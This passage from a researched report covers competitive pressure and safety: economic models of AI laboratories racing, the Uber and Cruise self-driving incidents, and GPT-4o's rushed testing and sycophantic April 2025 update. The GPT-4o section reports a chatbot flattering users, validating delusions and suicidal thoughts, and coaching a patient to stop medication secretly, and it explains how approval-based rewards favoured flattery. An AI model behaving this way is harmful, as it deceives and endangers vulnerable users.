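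Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offered them as judgements, not estimates from data. Gan also assumed the race, fixing the research share of racing laboratories at 50 per cent and then adjusting the strength of the contest until three laboratories would choose that share. The model therefore can't be evidence that real companies are racing. It shows that if they are racing this hard despite so much danger, impatience and indifference to each other's losses can't explain it, and something like a prize for arriving first must account for most of the pressure.

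In Gan's model, two causes account for the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, the prize and the laboratories' failure to count all the harm from their own research. The share due to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap, while removing it second closes only the remaining 39 per cent. The average is about 65 per cent. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes treats every gain from speed as if it were three times as large.

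In Gan's model, extra safety work would still leave a high risk if laboratories kept racing. If every laboratory had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the risk would be about 54 per cent with racing, compared with 4.1 per cent under a common rule with the same safety share. The racing laboratories respond by raising capability research to 75 per cent of their computing power, leaving none to serve customers. The model probably exaggerates this response because it assumes that laboratories earn nothing from serving customers.

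### One laboratory's restraint

A company that cares about safety might slow down by itself. In Gan's baseline, if one of the three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds all three. Most of that fall comes from the cautious laboratory's own cut, since under the hazard equation the risk would be about 61 per cent even if its rivals had not slowed down.

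A voluntary promise by all three laboratories to adopt the low share would not hold in this model either. Each could gain by breaking it, because at that share another month's delay reduces the hazard by far less than a racing laboratory would require to be willing to wait.

Publishing research findings works surprisingly well by comparison. Suppose every laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about capability, so that all of them work from the same frontier. No laboratory can then win the prize by moving faster than the others. Its research also brings forward everyone's arrival and raises everyone's danger in the same proportion, so it weighs the whole danger against only its own desire to get there sooner. Total research then falls to the level a common rule would set. Economists usually worry that companies will stop investing in research if competitors can copy it immediately,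 but here the lower investment reduces the danger.

Real publication would fall short of this because a delay in publishing gives the discoverer a head start, and companies would have a reason to keep their best work private. Findings would also reach foreign laboratories, which Gan leaves out. The hazard doesn't include deliberate misuse of what the laboratories publish, so the model can't show whether openness would be safer overall.

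### When the danger is smaller

Many people would reject a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, so Gan repeated the calculation with 25 per cent. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Removing the prize first closes 69 per cent of the gap, but the prize accounts for 44 per cent when the two orders are averaged, so the harm that laboratories ignore matters somewhat more at this level of danger.

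The model can't reproduce the assumed race if racing carries a risk below about 11.8 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, for example, a month's delay reduces the total hazard by only 0.0063. A laboratory that ignores its rivals' losses would need a reduction of 0.0075 to accept the delay, even with no prize to win. It would therefore already put more than half its computing power into research, and a prize of any positive value can't lower that share to 50 per cent. Laboratories still go fast at these lower risks, but the prize isn't needed to explain why.

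This is a problem for anyone applying the model, because the medians in the AI Impacts survey fall in this range. But Gan's figure applies to a world already in a full-speed takeoff, where the risk should be higher.

The model also cannot be fitted if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes exactly 50 per cent a stable choice. Each month at a given level of capability is so dangerous that hurrying through it avoids a lot of exposure. With the contest at its baseline strength, laboratories facing a 9-month or 12-month takeoff race at the maximum of 95 per cent. The fit also fails if a 12-month pause leaves the risk above about 49 per cent, or if more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from having capable systems rather than from training stronger ones, because waiting achieves less in both cases.

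### Fragmentation, and whether rivals respond

In Gan's baseline, each new laboratory brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies in an industry, and each company splits its share between speed and safety. When there are more companies, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

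They also find that above a critical number of companies, everyone keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. As an invented example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every company, and whoever reaches AGI first has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Reaching AGI is then worth −20 on average to the winner. But a company that drops out and leaves the prize to a rival can expect −60, because it still suffers any catastrophe and gains nothing from a safe AGI, so it stays in the race. This is the reasoning behind the belief that somebody else will build AGI anyway, which is correct in the model.

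The same critical number of companies determines whether giving them more resources is dangerous. More resources always bring AGI sooner. But when there are few companies, more resources may still reduce the risk, because each company can then work on safety alongside development, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Restricting access to chips could backfire in such a market. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

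Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one company's restraint. In their model, if a company can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut in one laboratory's research by slowing down only if the prize is large enough compared with what a laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses. Any prize is large enough with two laboratories, but it must be more than three times that amount with three laboratories and more than eight times with four. Below the threshold, rivals speed up. Gan's baseline has three laboratories and a prize exactly at the threshold, so a slight slowdown by one has no effect on the others. Neither model shows what real companies would do, but Gan's condition suggests that a pledge by one company is more likely to slow a single close rival than several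 rivals.

Each laboratory in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any moment and see what the other has done. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, which is slower than the companies' top speed in developing AI. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk losing all their future profits. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", which means developing AI only as fast as safety knowledge advances.

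The outcome depends on the size of the hazard. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's capability, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed. In the simplest case, the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both companies race, and no equilibrium of the basic model keeps them pacing forever.
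- If it lies between that figure and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, and each company does whatever it expects the other to do.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, and it is no longer stable for both companies to race in all circumstances.

The lower limit is roughly what two companies gain if both advance faster than safety research, and the upper limit is what a single company gains by doing so if it takes its rival's progress as given. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a smaller danger is enough to hold the companies back.

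In this model, a high hazard can lead the leader to pace itself, but not if AI has already run far ahead of safety. The leader would then lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it keeps racing. Even a low hazard makes disaster certain eventually, because the race never ends and the hazard never returns to zero. Companies accept this because they discount the distant future.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company can see its rival's new systems only when the rival releases them. If safety advances half as fast as full-speed development, a company that secretly races for six months builds a lead worth three months of full-speed development before anyone can react. In the middle range of risk, companies therefore keep pacing only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside assessors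 who work inside a company and track what it has built but not yet released.

This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the models differ in what the companies learn and when. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make one final choice, so knowing that the contest is close can only tempt them to cut corners. In the 2026 model, they learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. A company therefore gains less by breaking an understanding, because the other will soon find out and start racing too. Transparency makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Players in the race experiment saw every move and still often chose Unsafe.

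*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which only development creates danger and stopping is permanent. If companies detect a rival's stop too slowly, racing forever can become self-enforcing. If each company also gives too much weight to the possibility that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can even do harm, because a company loses less by continuing until its rival has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

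### When competition improves safety

The danger in all these models comes from a reward for speed, but competition can also reward safety. A company has a financial reason to run a safety test if the test costs less than the losses it expects to avoid. Those losses are the probability of an accident multiplied by the sum of the damages the company would pay and the business it would lose.

Suppose a test costs $20 million and removes a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of harm. The test is worth $50 million to society. But a company that would pay for only a tenth of the harm can expect to save only $5 million by running the test, so it skips it. A rival can make this worse, because a company that waits for test results may lose customers in the meantime. But a rival can also give the company more reason to test, because customers who are unhappy about an accident can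 switch to the rival, which they couldn't do if the company were a monopoly.

The second effect can outweigh the first only if customers can tell which product is safer. If they can't, a careful company has higher costs but can't charge more to cover them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace to its source. It also warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Competition should therefore improve safety most where failures are frequent, quick to appear and easy to trace, as when a coding tool deletes a customer's files.

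The risk of a rare disaster is harder to judge, because a good record is weak evidence of safety. If a careless company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, it has a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without one. A company with a tenth of that risk has a 99.9 per cent chance, so customers could hardly tell the two apart by their records. Independent tests could reveal the difference sooner if they measure the right danger and buyers trust the results.

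Liability can protect people who are not customers by making the company pay for harm to them. In the $20 million example, the company would run the test if it expected to pay for at least 40 per cent of the harm, even if no customer noticed. For catastrophes, Fudenberg and Koh similarly note that companies would find pacing easier to sustain if they bore some of society's losses as well as their own lost profits.

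The deterrent effect of lawsuits is limited because a company can't pay out more than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A company worth $1 trillion loses the same amount whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

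## The fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018

In the economic models, companies in a race give up safety for speed. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, and the records of the crash and the decisions before it are detailed enough to check whether a real company did the same. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* (2019) described hers as the first death involving a self-driving vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) follows the car's behaviour in fractions of a second.

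### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's vehicle operator, in the driver's seat, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9.58 pm, the car was doing about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

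| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Alternating between the two above | No response |
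| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software detected an emergency but held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounded and a gentle slowdown began |
| 0.02 | | | Operator took the wheel |
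| 0 | | | Car hit her at 39 mph |

The software used an object's label to predict where it would go. Whenever Herzberg's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It also never labelled her a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

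Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had also programmed the software to wait one second before braking hard. The operator got no warning when the wait began. After the wait, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would slow gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Removing the wait alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, by a calculation from the NTSB's figures, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Without that limit, immediate braking at the full strength Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared, would have reduced it to about 18 mph. The software had already lost more time by taking 4.4 seconds after detecting Herzberg to recognise the danger.

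The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to resolve conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, also repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and ran both systems together. It could therefore have done this earlier, which would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

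### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB said an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times. Uber had reason to expect the problem, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. A camera filmed every operator, but managers seldom looked at the recordings, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at hers.

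Until the autumn of 2017, a second person sat beside the driver and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to take. Uber told the investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, kept two people in each car.

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt,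 calling the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement, as contributing causes.

### Whether Uber was racing

The NTSB did not list pressure from rivals or deadlines among the causes of the crash. This is only weak evidence that competition played no part, because the agency investigates what failed and how to prevent it from happening again, a task that largely excludes a company's commercial strategy.

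The evidence of a race comes from the press and a court case. Five days after the crash, the New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had reported nearly 5,600 miles in California. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads. The Times also reported that Uber wanted to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018, and that managers were preparing a smooth demonstration ride that April for the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The Information later reported that a manager had warned executives by email days before the crash that the test cars were routinely having accidents.

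Waymo had also sued Uber over trade secrets, and the companies settled five weeks before Herzberg died. Waymo's lawyers produced a 2016 text message from Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left Google, telling Uber's then chief executive that they were in a race and that second place was the first loser. But Uber had dismissed Levandowski and replaced the chief executive before it took the second person out of its cars.

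Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, gave a different explanation in a statement attached to the NTSB report. He wrote that Uber dropped the observer because testing was going so well and note-taking had become easier. This resembles the way NASA grew used to damaged seals on the space shuttle, and it could happen without a competitor. But his account is hard to reconcile with the figure of 13 miles.

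Competition most plausibly contributed to the switch to one operator per car, which saved staff and let Uber put more cars on the road while it was behind. But Cruise was competing in the same market with two people in each car, so competition did not force Uber's decision. Other failures look more like carelessness. For example, watching some of the recordings it already had would hardly have delayed Uber.

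### Penalties and new rules

Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, reported that the company had promised to publish more safety information. In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, in exchange for shares, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

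Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. In 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

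Uber had chosen a state with few rules. In December 2016 it tested cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required, and they missed at least six red lights, as Fortune (2017) reported. California cancelled the cars' registrations. Uber then sent them to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed them. So a form of control existed before the accident, but a company in a hurry could avoid it by moving its tests to another state.

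Arizona barely changed its approach after the crash. The NTSB found that, as of November 2019, other developers could still test there in the same way Uber had. Pennsylvania responded more, publishing testing guidance in July 2018 that drew heavily on the crash. All six developers working in the state applied for its permit, although it was voluntary.

The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, to require developers to submit safety assessments, and to review those assessments. The assessments were still voluntary in 2025. An NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but it doesn't require them to show that a car is safe before testing it on public roads.

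### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

By 2023 Cruise, which had kept two people in its test cars, was running cars with nobody in them. That August a state commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Days later a Cruise car collided with an emergency vehicle, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* discusses the collision.

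On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not shown officials the part of the video with the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video to several regulators over a poor internet connection but had not told them about the dragging. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

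Cruise had also recalled its cars, and in August 2024 it agreed to recall 1,200 of them over unexpected hard braking, according to The Star's *AI and self-driving cars were once practically synonymous* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market.

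The evidence that Cruise was racing its competitors is more direct than the evidence about Uber. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety, and that Cruise's chief executive wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. The insiders were speaking after a scandal and may have wanted to blame their boss, but rapid expansion was also Cruise's public strategy.

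### Waymo's record

Waymo expanded more slowly and now has the best evidence of safety. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, because companies must report many minor crashes that ordinary drivers don't.

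ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Two years earlier, Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) had called the safety advantages of self-driving cars "aspirational". That description is now out of date for Waymo, at least on the roads it uses.

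Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles up to June 2026. They show 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo chose the method, which includes raising the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Even this distance is too short to compare deaths alone. American drivers cover more than 3 trillion miles a year, and 36,560 people died on the roads in 2018, as the NTSB told the Senate. That rate would mean only about three deaths in 271 million miles.

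In 2026 Waymo has more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities. According to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Tesla has robotaxis in several parts of Texas, including Austin, and Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas. In June Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving after incidents involving several cars. Companies generally have to report crashes to the federal government but not their driverless miles. Only Waymo publishes enough detail for a comparison, so neither customers nor regulators can tell whether its rivals are as safe.

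### Do careless firms lose?

Narayanan and Kapoor use the self-driving car industry as their main example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They contrast Waymo, which was cautious and leads the market, with Uber and Cruise, which were less careful and had to give up. Tesla was also aggressive, and they leave its fate open. They think that poor safety contributed to the failures and that the threat of losing a licence restrained companies.

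Cruise fits this well, because the suspension took its cars off the road in its main market while Waymo carried on. Uber fits less well, because it kept its programme for more than two and a half years after the crash and sold it during a pandemic that had badly hurt its main business. Careful companies can fail too. Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 without any comparable scandal, because its owners thought profits were too far away. Tesla is still expanding. There are too few of these companies to separate the effect of safety from the effect of funding, and Waymo had Alphabet's money behind it.

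The punishment also came late, and rivals learned little from it. Cruise saw what happened to Uber and still pushed ahead five years later. Customers did little of the punishing, and neither Herzberg nor the woman in San Francisco was a customer. Regulators acted because the harm was visible, the responsible company was obvious and there was a permit they could withdraw. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that without enough regulation and clear standards, self-driving companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly. The two cases support that view at least as well as they support relying on the market.

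Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument could fail for a company so large that "it might take down civilization with it". They consider such concentrated power a bigger problem than AI accidents, and want to prevent it by keeping AI decentralised. But a small company could also cause harm far beyond its customers if its system spread or damaged something many people depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that possibility separately, as a speculative risk of AI acting against its makers' intentions.

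Punishment removes a careless company only after it has hurt someone. If three careless companies each leave the market after one serious accident, three serious accidents have still happened. On the roads that may mean a few deaths, and the remaining companies can learn from them. Where a first accident could be a national disaster, permission to operate has to depend on evidence gathered beforehand. California already required some of this evidence in 2018, when a company had to test its cars under controlled conditions before getting a permit for public roads.

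## The release of GPT-4o and the harm attributed to it

GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, was the main model behind ChatGPT from May 2024 until August 2025. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to release it, whereas a company needs permission to test self-driving cars in California. Families of people who killed themselves after long conversations with the chatbot have since sued OpenAI. The first family to sue describes much the same sequence as Barrat did, in which a rival threatened OpenAI, OpenAI cut short its safety tests, and a faulty product harmed its users.

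### One week of tests

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference and showed its latest Gemini models. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, that testers had compressed the safety evaluations into one week to meet it, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The Post relied on three anonymous sources, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process."

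OpenAI rejected the criticism but did not dispute the timetable. A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week was enough, though the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with the company's leaders that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and promised to allow more time in future. The employees who complained had themselves expected the model to pass.

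Two former staff members gave the complaints some support. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates. But Saunders had left in February, so he can't have been describing the final tests of GPT-4o.

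Outsiders had little information about the model's safety until 8 August, almost three months after the launch, when OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). The report briefly discussed emotional reliance. Some early testers had spoken to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and OpenAI said this needed more study. The company therefore knew something about the danger later raised in the lawsuits.

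The Post gave no reason for the choice of date. Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI in 2025 over their son's death, allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, learned when Google would present Gemini and moved the launch from later in the year to the day before Google's event. The dates are consistent with this, and technology companies often try to draw attention away from a rival's event. But the dates don't establish how long OpenAI would otherwise have spent on testing. Internal messages might establish that, if the case gets far enough for the Raines' lawyers to use them in court.

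### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

To train such a model, OpenAI gives it a prompt, scores its answers, and adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

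OpenAI has not published the weights, but a hypothetical example shows the effect. Someone asks whether to leave their job for a doubtful business idea, and the model can answer candidly or flatter them.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score from user approval | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Total if approval counts for 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

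Once approval counts for more than 37.5 per cent, training favours flattery, although neither answer has changed.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good. Users also liked it in A/B tests, in which a small number of people try a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update anyway and later described this as "the wrong call".

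By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

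The episode partly fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the fault probably came from combining them. But OpenAI could return to a working earlier version within a day, which is more slack than Perrow's tightly coupled systems allow. A test for sycophancy might also have caught the fault before release.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a competitor. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the A/B test had also been more likely to return to the new version each day, and that this had counted in its favour. A chatbot company with no rivals would also want people to return, so this doesn't show that competition drove the decision. The Times also reported an October 2025 memo in which the head of ChatGPT told staff they faced the greatest competitive pressure yet and set a target for more daily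 users, but the memo came six months after the update and can't explain the April decision.

### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him practical help with suicide. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened.

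One of the Raines' claims is strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its court filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributes the harm, to the extent that anything caused it, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT and other improper use. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Both sides' descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and do harm in another. "Misuse" here is a legal defence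 against the user's own claim, not an allegation that someone deliberately used AI to hurt others.

In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined twelve California cases for pre-trial work and put them on hold until a new judge took charge. OpenAI supported combining the cases, but the Raines opposed it. Five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

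The other three plaintiffs survived. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, says ChatGPT persuaded him over three weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. The plaintiffs' lawyers blame several design choices, including a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner, and a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt.

Two more suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His mother's estate and his own each claim that ChatGPT fed his delusion that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers because the two raised different enough questions. The judge did not rule on whether either claim was true.

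Later suits allege other kinds of harm. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her medication over about 25 days and urged her to hide it from her doctors. They point out that OpenAI's rules for its models did not let users override limits on copyright, but set a weaker rule for medical advice. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

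In October 2026 eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. The main claim is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states say OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and they accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states seek civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims.

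Some plaintiffs are suing over deliberate violence, which is not an accident in the sense used here even if ChatGPT helped. Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University say the gunman used ChatGPT. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI answered that the law doesn't hold a chatbot responsible when someone uses facts from it to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. OpenAI has also argued in California that ChatGPT isn't a product, describing it as a service in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the courts agree, claims that depend on a defective product would fail, though negligence claims could survive.

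In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected a similar argument in a suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, over the death of a 14-year-old boy. She let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case.

The main allegations against OpenAI stood as follows in late 2026.

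| Allegation | Position |
|---|---|
| The May 2024 safety tests took one week | Admitted to the press; OpenAI says a week was enough |
| OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google | Pleaded, not decided |
| The April 2025 update was sycophantic, and OpenAI released it despite testers' doubts | Admitted |
| ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Admitted by OpenAI in August 2025 |
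| GPT-4o was a defective product | Pleaded and disputed |
| GPT-4o caused or contributed to Adam Raine's death | Pleaded and disputed |
| OpenAI misled parents about safety | Pleaded by the states and disputed |

No court is known to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI was still seeking dismissal of the Florida shooting cases on 25 November.

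### Does the chain hold?

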